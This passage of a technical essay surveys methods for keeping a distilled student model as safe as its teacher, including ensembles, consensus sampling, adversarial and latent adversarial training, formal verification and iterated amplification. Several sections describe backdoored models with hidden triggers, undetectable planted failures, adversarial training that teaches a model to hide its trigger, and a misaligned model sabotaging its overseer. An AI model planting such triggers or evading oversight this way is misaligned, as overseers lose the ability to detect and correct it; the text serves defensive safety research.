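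Many copies of a student may also ask at the same time. Christiano raised the possibility that all the safe systems in the world could stop together. On a smaller scale, suppose 1,000 delivery robots encounter a new kind of road sign on the same morning. If one teacher answers them one at a time and takes a minute for each, the last robot waits almost 17 hours. Engineers could reuse one answer for all the robots, but only if their situations are similar enough. Otherwise, each robot needs a safe way to wait, such as a backup controller that can hold it in a safe state.

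Asking the teacher protects only against harm from the student's outputs. Kosoy noted that a malign hypothesis might also affect the world through the physical side effects of running it. The best remedy she knew of was homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it, but it would make a large student much slower.

### What networks can use instead

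The usual substitute for a top set is an ensemble, a group of networks trained separately on the same teacher. The student acts if the networks agree and otherwise asks the teacher. Cohen and colleagues describe several experiments of this kind. Kunal Menda and his collaborators had an imitator defer to its teacher when its ensemble disagreed enough, and found that this made the imitator more robust. To reduce interruptions, Ryan Hoque and others had their student start asking when its estimated error passed one threshold and continue until the error fell below a lower one, so it asked more questions but in fewer separate periods. All these experiments used environments that restart.

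An ensemble protects the student from a dangerous error only if at least one of its networks doesn't make that error. Five networks that independently make the same error with probability 1% would all make it only once in ten billion decisions. But if one situation in 1,000 misleads all five in the same way, they will all make it in at least one decision in 1,000, and adding more networks of the same kind doesn't help. Hubinger thought there was strong evidence that networks from the same training process behave alike, and expected them to differ even less as they get larger. Cohen and colleagues call ensembles a possible step in the right direction, but won't endorse them where catastrophe is possible unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers every relevant kind of plausible model.

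A more deliberate method is to train dissenters. Kosoy suggested that, for each prediction, a second model be trained to predict the opposite, and that the two models then be compared by training time or size of weights. If the dissenter fits the teacher's records almost as easily, the records don't show which prediction is right, and the student should ask. In the warehouse where the green light was always on at bay 1, a dissenter could learn to follow the light and match every record. A student that normally drives to bay 1 would then have a reason to ask when the light moves, even if every network in an ordinary ensemble had learned "bay 1". Training a network for every decision would take a lot of computation, and Kosoy offered the idea without an experiment.

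She also proposed training one network to recognize when to ask. The network would train in artificial worlds where the true probabilities are known. It would score zero for asking, slightly more than zero for an accurate prediction, and much less for giving any outcome too high a probability. For example, if an accurate prediction scores 0.1, doubling the probability of some likely outcome would score about −0.8. Hubinger objected that a good training score doesn't guarantee that the network will optimize for that score in deployment. A network could also learn when to ask in the artificial worlds but fail to recognize doubtful cases in the real one.

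The closest recent method with a proof is consensus sampling, from Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*. It needs several models, at least some number m of which are safe, but engineers don't have to know which ones:

1. Pick a model at random and draw an output from it.
2. Calculate the probability that every model gives to this output.
3. Accept the output with a probability equal to the average of the m lowest values divided by the average of them all.
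4. If no output has passed after R attempts, abstain.

With up to R attempts, the probability of an unsafe output is at most R times the average for the m safest models. Suppose two of three students cause a catastrophe with probability 10⁻⁹ and a corrupted third does so half the time. With m = 2, a catastrophic output passes each check with a probability of about six in a billion, and the total risk over ten attempts stays below 10⁻⁸. This bound applies to each decision separately, so over 100 decisions the limit rises to 10⁻⁶. If no output passes, a distilled student could ask the teacher instead of abstaining.

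This theorem is much easier to apply than the conservative imitator's because it doesn't require the teacher's exact policy to be on a list. It does require the safe models to give high probability to some of the same outputs. If their overlap is 0.3, a student with ten attempts abstains about 3% of the time, but if it is 0.01, the student abstains 90% of the time. Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little. Students that choose among a few routes through a warehouse should abstain less often. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) modifies the method to identify and exclude models that are unsafe for a particular task. Excluding a model would be a mistake if it were the only one to detect a danger.

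The main weakness is still faults that the models share. Kalai and colleagues expect their method to work better against backdoors, which an attacker would have to plant in several models, than against jailbreaks, which often work on many models. Students distilled from one teacher share its records, so they are likely to share mistakes too, as models often share vulnerability to a jailbreak.

Engineers should therefore also send the teacher a random sample of the decisions on which all the networks agree. If the teacher found no errors in 3,000 such decisions, the engineers could conclude with 95% confidence that the networks are wrong in fewer than one unanimous decision in 1,000. This is a good way to compare ensembles, but a random sample will probably miss the rare inputs that mislead every network.

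## Training and testing for agreement on the worst inputs

Random testing is a poor way to find rare failures. A student that fails on a fraction p of inputs passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n (more exactly, ln 20 divided by n). After n tests without a failure, engineers can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. A thousand such tests give a limit of 0.3%, and a limit of 10⁻⁹ would require about three billion.

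*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) estimates how likely a model is to fail after passing its tests. Suppose every failure rate from 0 to 1 seems equally likely before testing. If the model passes n tests and then makes m decisions in deployment, the chance of at least one failure is m/(n + m + 1). After a million clean tests, that is about 1% for the next 10,000 decisions and 50% for the next million. The probability is almost the same for a student that deliberately fails at whatever rate gives it the best chance of passing the tests and failing afterward. Both calculations assume that deployment is statistically identical to testing.

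### Searching for disagreement

The alternative to sampling is to look for the inputs where student and teacher differ most, and to train the student on those. The aim is to solve

min over θ of [ max over x in X of D(S_θ(x), T(x)) ].

Here S_θ(x) is the action distribution of a student with weights θ in situation x, T(x) is the teacher's, D is a distance such as total variation, and X is the set of situations the guarantee must cover.

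A small maximum is a much stronger guarantee than a small average, because it holds however often each situation comes up. If a mistake leads the student to another situation in X, the limit still applies there. If the teacher is deterministic, the maximum needn't even be very small. When the total variation distance is below 1/2 everywhere in X, the student gives the teacher's action more than half of its probability in every situation in X, so a student that always takes its most probable action matches the teacher throughout X. As long as runs stay within X, that student preserves even a 10⁻⁹ bound or an absolute prohibition that the teacher satisfies.

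Unfortunately X is usually far too large to search completely. A colour image of only 32 by 32 pixels has about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible values. Adversarial training searches part of the set in a loop:

1. Train a student on the teacher's answers.
2. Have an adversary, which can be a program or a person, look for situations where the student disagrees badly with the teacher.
3. Ask the teacher for the right answer in each one.
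4. Add these answers to the training data and train the student again.
5. Repeat until the adversary rarely succeeds, then test the student against adversaries that played no part in training.

DAgger covers only the situations that the student happens to reach, but an adversary can look anywhere. The largest disagreement it finds is only a lower limit on the true maximum, though, so a failed search doesn't prove agreement. (Nine rounds of this kind of training still left KataGo beatable.)

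The search is also slow when the teacher is slow, because the adversary needs the teacher's answer to measure each disagreement. If each answer takes a minute, checking 10,000 candidate situations takes about a week. Searching first for disagreements among several fast students would save time but miss the mistakes they share.

### Robust distillation of image classifiers

Researchers have studied adversarial training most thoroughly in image classifiers, where tiny changes to a picture can change the classifier's answer. The usual attack, projected gradient descent, calculates how each pixel affects the network's loss, changes every pixel slightly to increase that loss, and repeats. A limit on the total change keeps the picture looking the same to a person.

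In *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019) combined this with distillation. They attacked the student at each training step and trained it to give the same answer on the altered image as the teacher gave on the original. Their main tests used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and allowed each colour value to change by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Every student in the table is a MobileNetV2, a network small enough for phones.

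| Teacher, with its accuracy under attack | Training method | Student's ordinary accuracy | Student's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, ordinary (0%) | Ordinary distillation | 93.5% | 0% |
| ResNet18, ordinary (0%) | Robust distillation | 84.2% | 44.6% |
| ResNet18, robust (44.5%) | Ordinary distillation | 76.9% | 38.2% |
| ResNet18, robust (44.5%) | Robust distillation | 79.5% | 50.2% |
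| WideResNet, robust (45.8%) | Ordinary distillation | 92.5% | 5.5% |
| None | Adversarial training on true labels | 80.5% | 46.9% |

Ordinary distillation does not reliably pass on robustness. Two teachers with nearly the same accuracy under attack produced students with 38.2% and 5.5% accuracy under attack. With the first teacher, giving the true labels just 5% of the weight in the loss reduced the student's accuracy under attack to 9.7% but raised its accuracy on ordinary images to 91.6%, so an engineer who tested only on ordinary images would have seen an improvement.

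Robust distillation did much better, but most of the benefit seems to come from the attacks during training, not from the teacher. A teacher with no robustness produced a student that was right 44.6% of the time under attack, and adversarial training without a teacher reached 46.9%. Using a robust ResNet18 as the teacher raised this to 50.2%, which is higher than the teacher's own score. That is a good result for image classification, but the student can't be reproducing its teacher's behaviour under attack if it does better than the teacher, and it still gets about half the attacked images wrong.

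The loss is also wrong for many planners. It trains the student to give the same answer throughout a small region around each example, which suits photographs because a slight alteration rarely changes what they show. A planner's safe route, like the quadcopter's around banned zones, can change abruptly when the destination moves slightly, and the student then has to match the new route. Goldblum and colleagues tried comparing student and teacher on the same altered image, and both kinds of accuracy fell. AdaAD, a successor that Bo Huang and others published in 2023, made this comparison work by also having the attack search for inputs where the two networks disagree most. This is much closer to the minimization above, but it requires an extra query to the teacher at every step of every attack.

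### Redwood Research's injury classifier

Pixel limits make the adversary's task easy to define, but real failures needn't be close to any training example. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) removed the limit. Its system received three sentences of fan fiction and had to write a fourth in which nobody was injured. A language model proposed sentences, and a classifier with 304 million parameters discarded any it scored as too likely to contain an injury. Paid labellers acted as the slow teacher, since they could judge tens of thousands of examples for training but not every sentence in deployment.

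The researchers attacked the classifier in three rounds. Contractors first wrote injurious passages that it missed. GPT-3 then paraphrased these passages. In the last round, contractors used a tool that highlighted the most influential words and listed replacements, ranked by how much each lowered the injury score. The three rounds contributed about 19,000 training examples.

| Measure | Before adversarial training | After |
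|---|---|---|
| Injuries missed in a random sample | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Average time to find a failure by hand | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

People labeled a random sample of 100,033 passages, about 50,000 for every missed injury they found. A contractor with the tool needed 13 minutes to find one. This is a strong argument for searching, and it also shows that a random sample could not measure the improvement.

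Training roughly doubled the time an attack took. The final classifier caught most of the passages that had fooled earlier versions, and the passages that fooled it usually fooled the earlier versions too, so training seems to have fixed old faults without adding many new ones. But attackers still found a failure every 26 minutes, which is far from worst-case reliability.

The low miss rate on random text came mostly from a strict threshold. The filter discarded any sentence with an injury score above about 0.2%. This removed about a quarter of the harmless sentences, but readers still rated the remaining sentences almost as highly as unfiltered ones. Discarding some harmless sentences matters little when a story can continue in many other harmless ways, but a controller with only one safe action available must not reject it.

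The researchers later said that their first announcement had been too positive and that they had fallen well short of the system they had hoped for, one that never produced text describing an injury as far as anyone could tell. After about 40 minutes with the tool, one of them made a passage in which a character's eyes explode and he dies. The classifier gave it a 0.1% chance of containing an injury. The researchers also suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognise the contractors' style of attack. With the threshold at 50%, it still let through over 99% of a held-out set of tool-assisted examples, most of which contained injuries, so it had hardly learned from examples of this kind.

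The researchers blamed small models, too few rounds of retraining and a shortage of blatant examples, and didn't conclude that adversarial training must fail. They also regretted that the task let the classifier fail simply because it didn't understand the text. A larger model would understand more, but they were more interested in failures that require competence, where a model can cause harm and must learn not to.

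If a student disagrees with its teacher because it is too small to compute the right answer, training on adversarial examples will mostly replace its mistakes with different ones, and it needs more capacity. If it could compute the answer but has learned a different rule, such as driving to bay 1 instead of to the green light, a few well-chosen examples may be enough to correct it.

### Inputs that nobody can construct

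Adversarial training can correct a failure only if the adversary can produce an input that triggers it. Paul Christiano described a model for which this is impossible. The model behaves well until its input contains the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose factors nobody has published. It can check a proposed pair with one multiplication, but an adversary would have to factor the number to trigger the failure during training. If someone publishes the factors after deployment, the model will start to misbehave.

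Less exotic triggers cause the same problem. Producing a valid record of Bitcoin transactions through 2030 takes so much computing that nobody can forge one in advance. A model that acts differently when given such a record would pass every test before 2030.

Relaxation makes the adversary's task easier by letting it search a larger set than the real inputs. In Christiano's version, the adversary only has to describe an input, for example as "one that contains the factors of RSA-2048". An overseer estimates how likely the student is to behave unacceptably on an input that fits the description, and training penalises the student accordingly. The student can differ from the teacher without behaving unacceptably, for example by making an honest mistake or doing nothing. For a distilled student, an action would naturally count as unacceptable if it breaks the property in the teacher's theorem.

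A relaxation is sound if it meets two conditions:

- It covers every real failure. If the student would behave unacceptably on some real input, the adversary can find a description (or another relaxed input) that exposes this.
- It doesn't punish a good student for impossible cases. A student that behaves acceptably on every real input can also pass the relaxed test, or can learn to without much difficulty.

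The second condition rules out descriptions such as "an input that would make the student want to kill everyone". No student could pass, because the description assumes the failure that the adversary is looking for. To handle such cases, Hubinger multiplies the probability that an input fitting the description turns up in deployment by the probability that the student then misbehaves. If the factors of RSA-2048 had a 5% chance of turning up and the student would then misbehave 80% of the time, the risk would be 4%. For a good student, the probability of an input that would make it want to kill everyone is close to zero, so that description adds almost nothing to the penalty.

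The overseer has the hardest job because it must predict how the student would act on inputs it can't show the student. Hubinger argues that this may be feasible, because a condition can't affect the student's behaviour if the student can't check whether it's true. The overseer therefore needs to consider only conditions the student could recognise, and an overseer that knows everything the student knows should be able to list them. It would also need to read the student's internal computations reliably, which current tools don't allow. Hubinger's overseer is an assisted copy of the model it oversees, so a misaligned model might sabotage the check.

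### Perturbing internal activations

The adversary can also change the student's activations directly instead of the input. Christiano's model presumably has an activation that records whether the factors are correct. An adversary that switches it on can trigger the bad behaviour without finding the factors.

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, write a network as g(f(x)), where f is its first few layers and g is the rest. For each example x with correct answer y, the two kinds of training minimize

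- adversarial training: max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(x + δ)), y);
- latent adversarial training: max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(x) + δ), y).

L is the loss, δ is the adversary's change and ε is the limit on the size of δ. The second search is a relaxation because many of the activations it can produce don't correspond to any real input.

Choosing an ε that meets both soundness conditions is hard. Suppose two students each brake a car when one activation is above 0.5. In student A, every pedestrian produces an activation of at least 0.9. In student B, ordinary pedestrians do too, but a pedestrian in an unusual costume that is absent from the training data produces only 0.4. If ε is 0.3, the adversary can lower the activation for ordinary pedestrians only to 0.6, so both students pass and B's fault goes unnoticed. If ε is 0.5, the adversary can lower it to 0.4, so both students fail, although A is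 safe. Further training might give both students a wider margin, but it might also make them brake unnecessarily, for example for lampposts.

Casper and colleagues planted eight trojans in each network. A trojan is a hidden rule that produces a chosen wrong answer when a trigger appears. They then trained the networks on clean data with one of the two methods, without using the triggers, and compared the trade-offs between ordinary performance and robustness.

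For an image classifier, the latent method produced a 68% greater improvement than adversarial training, both against 18 unfamiliar attacks and against trojans triggered by a small patch. Its advantage was only 1.5% for trojans triggered by natural features of a picture, and about 1% on Redwood Research's injury data. For Llama-2-7B-chat, a language model with 7 billion parameters, the latent method removed trojans better with one clean dataset, while ordinary adversarial training removed the same trojans better with the other.

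In some settings, training on clean data further entrenched the language model's trojans. This happened with both methods, and even with random changes to the activations instead of an adversary's. In the image experiment, ordinary adversarial training often made the network more vulnerable to kinds of attack it hadn't trained on. Hubinger and colleagues had already found that adversarial training could teach a language model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so the bad behaviour remained but was harder to find.

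Later in 2024, Abhay Sheshadri, Aidan Ewart and others had the adversary change the activations to produce a particular kind of harmful answer, instead of just increasing the loss. On models with up to 8 billion parameters, this improved resistance to jailbreaks and removed planted backdoors better than standard methods, without knowledge of the triggers.

These results make the latent method worth trying on a student, but engineers can't assume that it will help. Its effect depends on the choice of layer, and nobody has a principled way to set ε. As a precaution, engineers can plant a known fault in a copy of the student, train the copy in the same way, and check whether the fault has disappeared or only become harder to trigger. Even if the fault disappears, the test doesn't show that training removed other kinds of faults.

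### Proving a limit with bound propagation

A proof can cover infinitely many inputs at once. Bound propagation starts with a range for each input value and computes, layer by layer, the range each value in the network could take.

Take a tiny braking network with two sensor readings, where a is between 0.4 and 0.6 and b is between 0.1 and 0.3. It computes

h₁ = max(0, a − b), h₂ = max(0, a + b − 0.5), s = h₁ − h₂ + 0.25,

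and it brakes if s is positive. We want to prove that it always brakes.

1. The smallest possible a − b is 0.4 − 0.3 and the largest is 0.6 − 0.1, so h₁ is between 0.1 and 0.5.
2. By the same reasoning, h₂ is between 0 and 0.4.
3. The smallest s that these ranges allow is 0.1 − 0.4 + 0.25 = −0.05.

The proof fails even though the network is safe. In these ranges s equals 0.75 − 2b, which is never below 0.15. The calculation combined the smallest h₁, which needs a = 0.4, with the largest h₂, which needs a = 0.6, and a can't be both. Splitting the range of a at 0.5 fixes the proof. In the lower half, s is at least 0.1 − 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.05, and in the upper half it is at least 0.2 − 0.4 + 0.25 = 0.05. The network therefore brakes for every pair of readings.

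Bound propagation is another relaxation. It always meets the first condition, since the ranges include every value that a real input can produce. But it often rejects safe networks, because the ranges also include impossible combinations of values, which accumulate from layer to layer. Splitting the input ranges removes these combinations but multiplies the cases to check. Halving the range of each of 20 inputs gives about a million cases, and doing so for 100 inputs gives about 10³⁰. Better verifiers keep track of how values depend on each other and split only where it helps, but exact verification of such networks is NP-complete in general.

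Public verifiers can handle image networks with millions of parameters, though they usually check only small changes to one image at a time. Even a small language model has around a thousand times as many parameters. Small controllers that take a few sensor readings are the best candidates for verification. Hertneck and colleagues' reactor is a good example because its safety theorem requires a limit on the student's error in every state.

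An ideal Bayesian planner isn't a network, so engineers usually can't propagate ranges through it to compare it with the student. It is easier to prove the safety property of the student directly, without relying on the teacher. For example, they could prove that the student brakes whenever the sensors show someone within two metres.

### Converting the policy into rules

Another approach is to use a student that is easier to analyse than a network. In *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) turned a trained network into a program in Prolog, a language for logical rules. The program has an ordered list of rules, such as "if the key is in direction D, move in direction D", and follows the first rule that applies.

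In the main test, an agent had to fetch a key and open a door to reach a goal. The task has 16,944 reachable states, few enough to record the teacher's preferred action in every one, so Garrido-Merchán could calculate the disagreement between program and teacher exactly. The reported rate is an average weighted by how often the teacher visits each state. But the complete list of disagreements is also available, so engineers could check each one against a safety rule, however rarely the teacher visits that state.

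The paper also shows how loose the standard bound on lost reward can be. Future rewards count for 1% less with each step, which gives an effective horizon of 100 decisions. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, a disagreement rate of 0.001 could in the worst case lose 2 × 0.001 × 100² = 20 units of reward. The exact loss is instead

100 × Σ d(s) A(s),

where the sum covers the states s in which the two disagree, d(s) is how often the teacher visits s, and A(s) is how much the student would gain by taking the teacher's action once. If A(s) is 0.02 in each of these states, the loss is only 0.002. In the experiments, a certificate based on this formula was typically about 13,700 times tighter than the standard bound, and it was informative in all 15 runs.

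A last stage edits the rules to earn more reward. When the teacher's training had stopped early, the edited program beat the teacher in every run. Engineers should leave this stage out if the student has to inherit a safety theorem, because the edits move the program away from the teacher by design and are accepted based only on reward.

The size of the teacher hardly matters, because the method needs only its action in each state. A planner that takes a minute per decision could label all 16,944 states in 12 days. The resulting table would already match the teacher in every state, so the main benefits of the rules are that people can read them and that they may apply elsewhere. In a similar task, nine rules learned on an 8 × 8 grid also worked on a 16 × 16 grid, while decision trees based on coordinates failed completely.

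The main limit is the number of states. A theoretical teacher often chooses its action based on the whole history, and with only two possible observations per step, there are about 10³⁰ histories of 100 steps. Continuous sensor readings also lead to a very large number of states. Garrido-Merchán proves that dividing each reading into B ranges can reduce disagreement in proportion to 1/B, but if the teacher's choice depends on a sloping boundary between readings, the number of rules grows at least as fast as Bᵈ⁻¹, where d is the number of readings. With 100 ranges, that is on the order of a million rules for four readings and ten billion for six.

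### Planted failures that no test can find

No feasible test can find certain failures. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir showed how someone who controls a network's training could plant such a failure. Their first method uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The altered network checks whether part of its input is a valid signature for the rest. If so, it gives whatever answer the attacker wants, and otherwise it behaves exactly like the original network.

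Finding even one input where the two networks differ is as hard as forging a digital signature. No practical amount of random testing, adversarial training or comparison with the teacher will find one, whatever the size of the networks. But someone who studied the weights might notice the part that checks signatures.

The second method hides the fault even from a person who can read all the weights. The proof covers only simple networks with one layer of random features, and it assumes that a certain lattice problem is hard to solve. Within those limits, no fast, sound verifier can certify even the clean networks. It would have to refuse networks with a planted fault, so certifying the clean ones would tell the two kinds apart, which the proof rules out.

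These results assume a deliberate attacker, and nothing suggests that ordinary training would produce a signature check by accident. Engineers who train their own student on their teacher's records therefore face much less risk than those who download one. If they can't trust the student's origin, they should enforce the safety property outside the student. For example, a filter that simulates each proposed plan will reject one that hits a person, whatever signature triggered it.

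## Repeating distillation in amplification schemes

A student trained by imitation is unlikely to become much more capable than its teacher. Paul Christiano's iterated distillation and amplification tries to get around this limit by using each student to build a stronger teacher for the next student. If every round preserved safety, the final system could be far more capable than any person and as safe as the first teacher.

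### How a round works

1. A person receives a question that is too hard to answer alone and splits it into easier subquestions.
2. Copies of the current model answer the subquestions, and the person combines their answers. The person and the copies together are the amplified teacher, or team.
3. Engineers collect many of the team's answers and train a student to give the same answers directly, without splitting the question.
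4. The student replaces the copies, and the cycle starts again.

OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) uses the example of defending a computer network. A person could ask about attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. Splitting these questions further produces ones a person can answer unaided, such as whether one line in a log file looks suspicious.

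The team that each student imitates grows quickly with each round. If the initial model is useless and the person always consults two copies of the latest model, the first student imitates one person, the second imitates a team of three, and the tenth imitates a team of 1,023.

Christiano's *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* compares amplification to AlphaGo Zero, which, like KataGo, repeatedly distils its own search into its network to make the next search stronger. The rules of Go determine who won, so the results of games can correct the network's mistakes. Amplification has no such outside score, because the goal exists only in how the person splits questions and combines answers, so nothing external corrects the system if it drifts over repeated distillations.

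### The 2018 experiments and later work

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, tried the method on five small algorithmic problems. In one, the student had to find where an item ends up after the same shuffle of 64 items is repeated up to 63 times. The team split a question about 20 shuffles into two, first asking where ten shuffles take the item and then where ten more take it from there. A short hand-written program replaced the person.

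The students learned all five problems almost as fast as students trained on the correct answers. Amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the hand-written program per problem, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. But amplification used about twice as much computation per question.

These results show that training can remain stable while the teacher keeps changing. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't show whether people can split up real problems. They also point out that a student may solve a problem in a completely different way from the team, so it may lose the protection of having a person examine each step.

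Later work has tested parts of the cycle separately. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) repeated the distillation step without amplification in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. They gave a language model a trait, such as misanthropy or superstitious optimism, and trained a chain of models, each on text written by the previous one. Another model scored the strength of the trait from 1 to 100.

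When every student started from the original weights, the trait usually held steady or faded. When models wrote free-form documents, it grew by 15 points or more in only 12 of 270 trials. With enough data, one trait lasted for 20 rounds. The outcome could depend on tiny changes, though. Superstitious optimism grew in one chain that began with 24 examples, but almost disappeared by the sixth round when the researchers started with 26.

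Traits grew much more reliably when the researchers trained each model to prefer its predecessor's answers to the original model's and let it continue from its predecessor's weights. Restarting each model from the original weights mostly prevented this growth, so engineers who repeat distillation should do the same if they can. Traits can still fade, which is good if the trait is harmful but bad if it is a safety property that has to survive every round. A score out of 100 is also too coarse to detect a loss of one in 10,000.

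Repeated imitation can become more like reinforcement learning when each model trains only on selected outputs, because the selection acts as a hidden reward. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) describes models that became better planners after repeated training on their predecessors' valid plans. Engineers know what the reward is when a program checks the plans, but if users decide which outputs to keep, the reward may favour behaviour that nobody intended.

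### How errors accumulate

Suppose amplification adds no failures and each distillation increases the probability of failure by at most d. After K rounds, the total increase is at most Kd. With d = 0.01, ten rounds could add 10 percentage points. To guarantee a total increase below 10⁻⁹ over ten rounds, d would have to be below 10⁻¹⁰.

Amplification usually adds failures because the team calls the model many times. If a model fails on one question in 10,000 and the team calls it 1,000 times, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. If any failed call spoils the final answer, even a perfect copy of this team fails on about 9.5% of questions. A second team that makes 1,000 calls to that copy is almost certain to fail.

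How bad this is depends on the task. In the shuffling problem, one wrong answer usually ruins the result, but a person comparing two transit system designs might notice an absurd cost estimate and ask again. If only one failed call in 1,000 spoiled the final answer, the team's failure rate would stay at about one in 10,000. This tolerance works best against accidental errors, since a copy trying to mislead the person would avoid absurd answers.

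Using a conservative imitator as the student would not remove the problem either. Michael Cohen expected its error bounds to chain together over rounds but to grow with each round.

### Voting among copies

Christiano's remedy, reliability amplification, is to have several copies do the same work and compare the results. In the simplest version, three copies answer every subquestion and the team uses the majority answer. If each copy fails independently with probability 10⁻⁴, at least two of them fail with probability 3 × 10⁻⁸. Over 1,000 subquestions, the team's failure rate falls from 9.5% to about 0.003%, but the work takes three times as much computation.

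Voting only helps if the copies are already reliable. With 1,000 subquestions and three votes on each, copies that fail at rate e produce a team that fails at a rate of roughly 3,000e², which is lower than e only when e is below one in 3,000. A model that fails once in 1,000 questions would produce a team that fails about three times in 1,000.

Under ideal conditions, voting could stop errors from accumulating across rounds. If each distillation adds a failure rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, the student's total failure rate levels off at about 6 × 10⁻⁵, no matter how many rounds follow. At 10⁻⁴ per distillation, the total rises slowly at first, then increasingly fast.

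Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, showed how much voting can do on a suitable task. They used a small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. A separate call handled each move, and the system kept sampling answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. If p is the chance that a single answer is right, and the only competitor is one wrong answer, the right answer wins with probability

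1 / [1 + ((1 − p)/p)³].

The system made no mistakes in the whole puzzle. At an error rate of one in 1,000 answers, the chance of choosing the wrong move is about one in a billion, so the chance of any mistake in the puzzle is about 0.1%.

Even there, the errors weren't fully independent. If they had been, the first two votes would both have been wrong on one or two moves at most, but this happened considerably more often when the researchers kept every answer. Discarding long or badly formatted answers removed some of these shared errors. One move still took 18 rounds of voting. The puzzle was also unusually well suited to voting, because every move had a single right answer and the prompt explained the strategy.

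Many questions have several good answers, which makes votes harder to count. Suppose a model picks at random from 99 good answers and one bad one. Its copies will rarely agree, and if they can't recognise each other's good answers, no vote can reduce the failure rate below 1%. Christiano therefore suggests having three copies discuss the question, propose an answer each, and vote on which answers they approve of. He acknowledges that this could fail if a bad copy is much more capable than the others, because it could win the argument.

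The greatest difficulty is that the copies have the same weights. If each one always gives its most probable answer, three copies asked the same question will give the same answer, and voting does nothing. Random sampling makes their accidental slips differ, but leaves them with the same misconceptions. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives a formula for the number of independent votes that N correlated votes are worth:

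N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ],

where ρ is the average correlation between their errors. At ρ = 0.3, eight votes are worth about 2.6 independent ones, and no number of votes is worth more than about 3.3. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) proves the corresponding limit, which is that extra voters eventually stop making the share of correct votes more predictable.

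Suppose half of the model's failures are random and the other half occur on questions that every copy gets wrong, which make up one in 20,000. Voting removes almost all the random failures, but a team that asks 1,000 subquestions still has about a 4.9% chance of asking at least one that every copy gets wrong.

Using different models has limited benefit because they often make the same mistakes. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) roughly estimated a correlation of 0.59 between different models' errors, which would make 30 answers worth about 1.65 independent ones. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. *Correlated Errors in Large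 Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agree more often when they are wrong, so the problem could get worse as models improve. These studies measured wrong answers, not dangerous behaviour, but there is little reason to assume that safety failures are more independent.

Christiano treats inputs that defeat every copy as a separate problem. He proposes showing each copy only a small piece of the information, so that no copy receives a complete dangerous input. In his 2018 post *Prize for probable problems*, he offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. In one of the winning replies, eric_langlois argued that copies exchanging small messages could still carry out almost any computation together. An attacker's input might then control the team without corrupting any single copy. Splitting the information into small pieces could also make the attack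 harder to notice.

### The inductive argument

The case for repeating the cycle resembles a proof by induction:

1. The first student, which learns from a person, has the safety property.
2. If a model has the property, so does a team made up of a person and many copies of that model.
3. If the team has the property, so does the student that it trains and checks.
4. Every later student therefore has the property.

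A theorem about the original teacher supports only the start of this argument, because from the second round on, the teacher is a team that includes trained networks, which the theorem doesn't cover. If the original teacher is a person, there may be no theorem at all, and some critics doubt that people are safe enough to serve as the original teacher.

The argument also needs nearly every step to hold with near certainty. If each round preserves the property with probability 99.9%, the property has about a 90% chance of surviving 100 rounds and about a 37% chance of surviving 1,000. Smaller increases in ability should make each student easier to check, but they require more rounds.

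### Whether the team can check its student

Checking the student should be easier than in ordinary oversight, because the team is meant to be more capable than the student. The team loses that advantage if amplification adds little ability or the student finds a way to hide something.

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels (2025) studied chains in which each trusted model oversees a stronger one, which then becomes the next overseer. At a gap of 400 Elo points, roughly the gap between Stockfish and its distilled student, oversight had an estimated 51.7% chance of success in a debate game, 13.5% in the deception game Mafia, 10.0% when the overseer had to find a backdoor in code, and 9.4% in a war game. The rates were lower still for stronger systems. Oversight should do better when amplification works, because the overseer is then the stronger side, but these rates show how much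 the scheme depends on amplification working.

A student that agrees with the team on ordinary questions may still be less safe than the team on other inputs that matter. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), by Evan Hubinger, defines the training target as the answers of a person with access to the model. Hubinger thinks amplification addresses what to train for, but not whether the network learns the intended objective. He therefore also has the team oversee the student whenever the target changes. For example, the team could use relaxed adversarial training to look for failures that it can't trigger with real inputs.

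Christiano proposes making oversight part of training throughout. About half of the questions given to the team would be about whether the current student is safe, which the team would check by searching for an input on which the student behaves badly. The team doesn't have to succeed every time. Missing a fault in 10% of searches doesn't mean that the student misbehaves on 10% of inputs. The team can also search again, and three independent searches would all miss the fault only 0.1% of the time.

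Repeated searches by the same model are unlikely to be independent, so the true figure could be much closer to 10%. A critic also objected that some students could be unsafe even if most are found safe over the course of training. Christiano replied that engineers could freeze a promising student and test it for much longer before using it.

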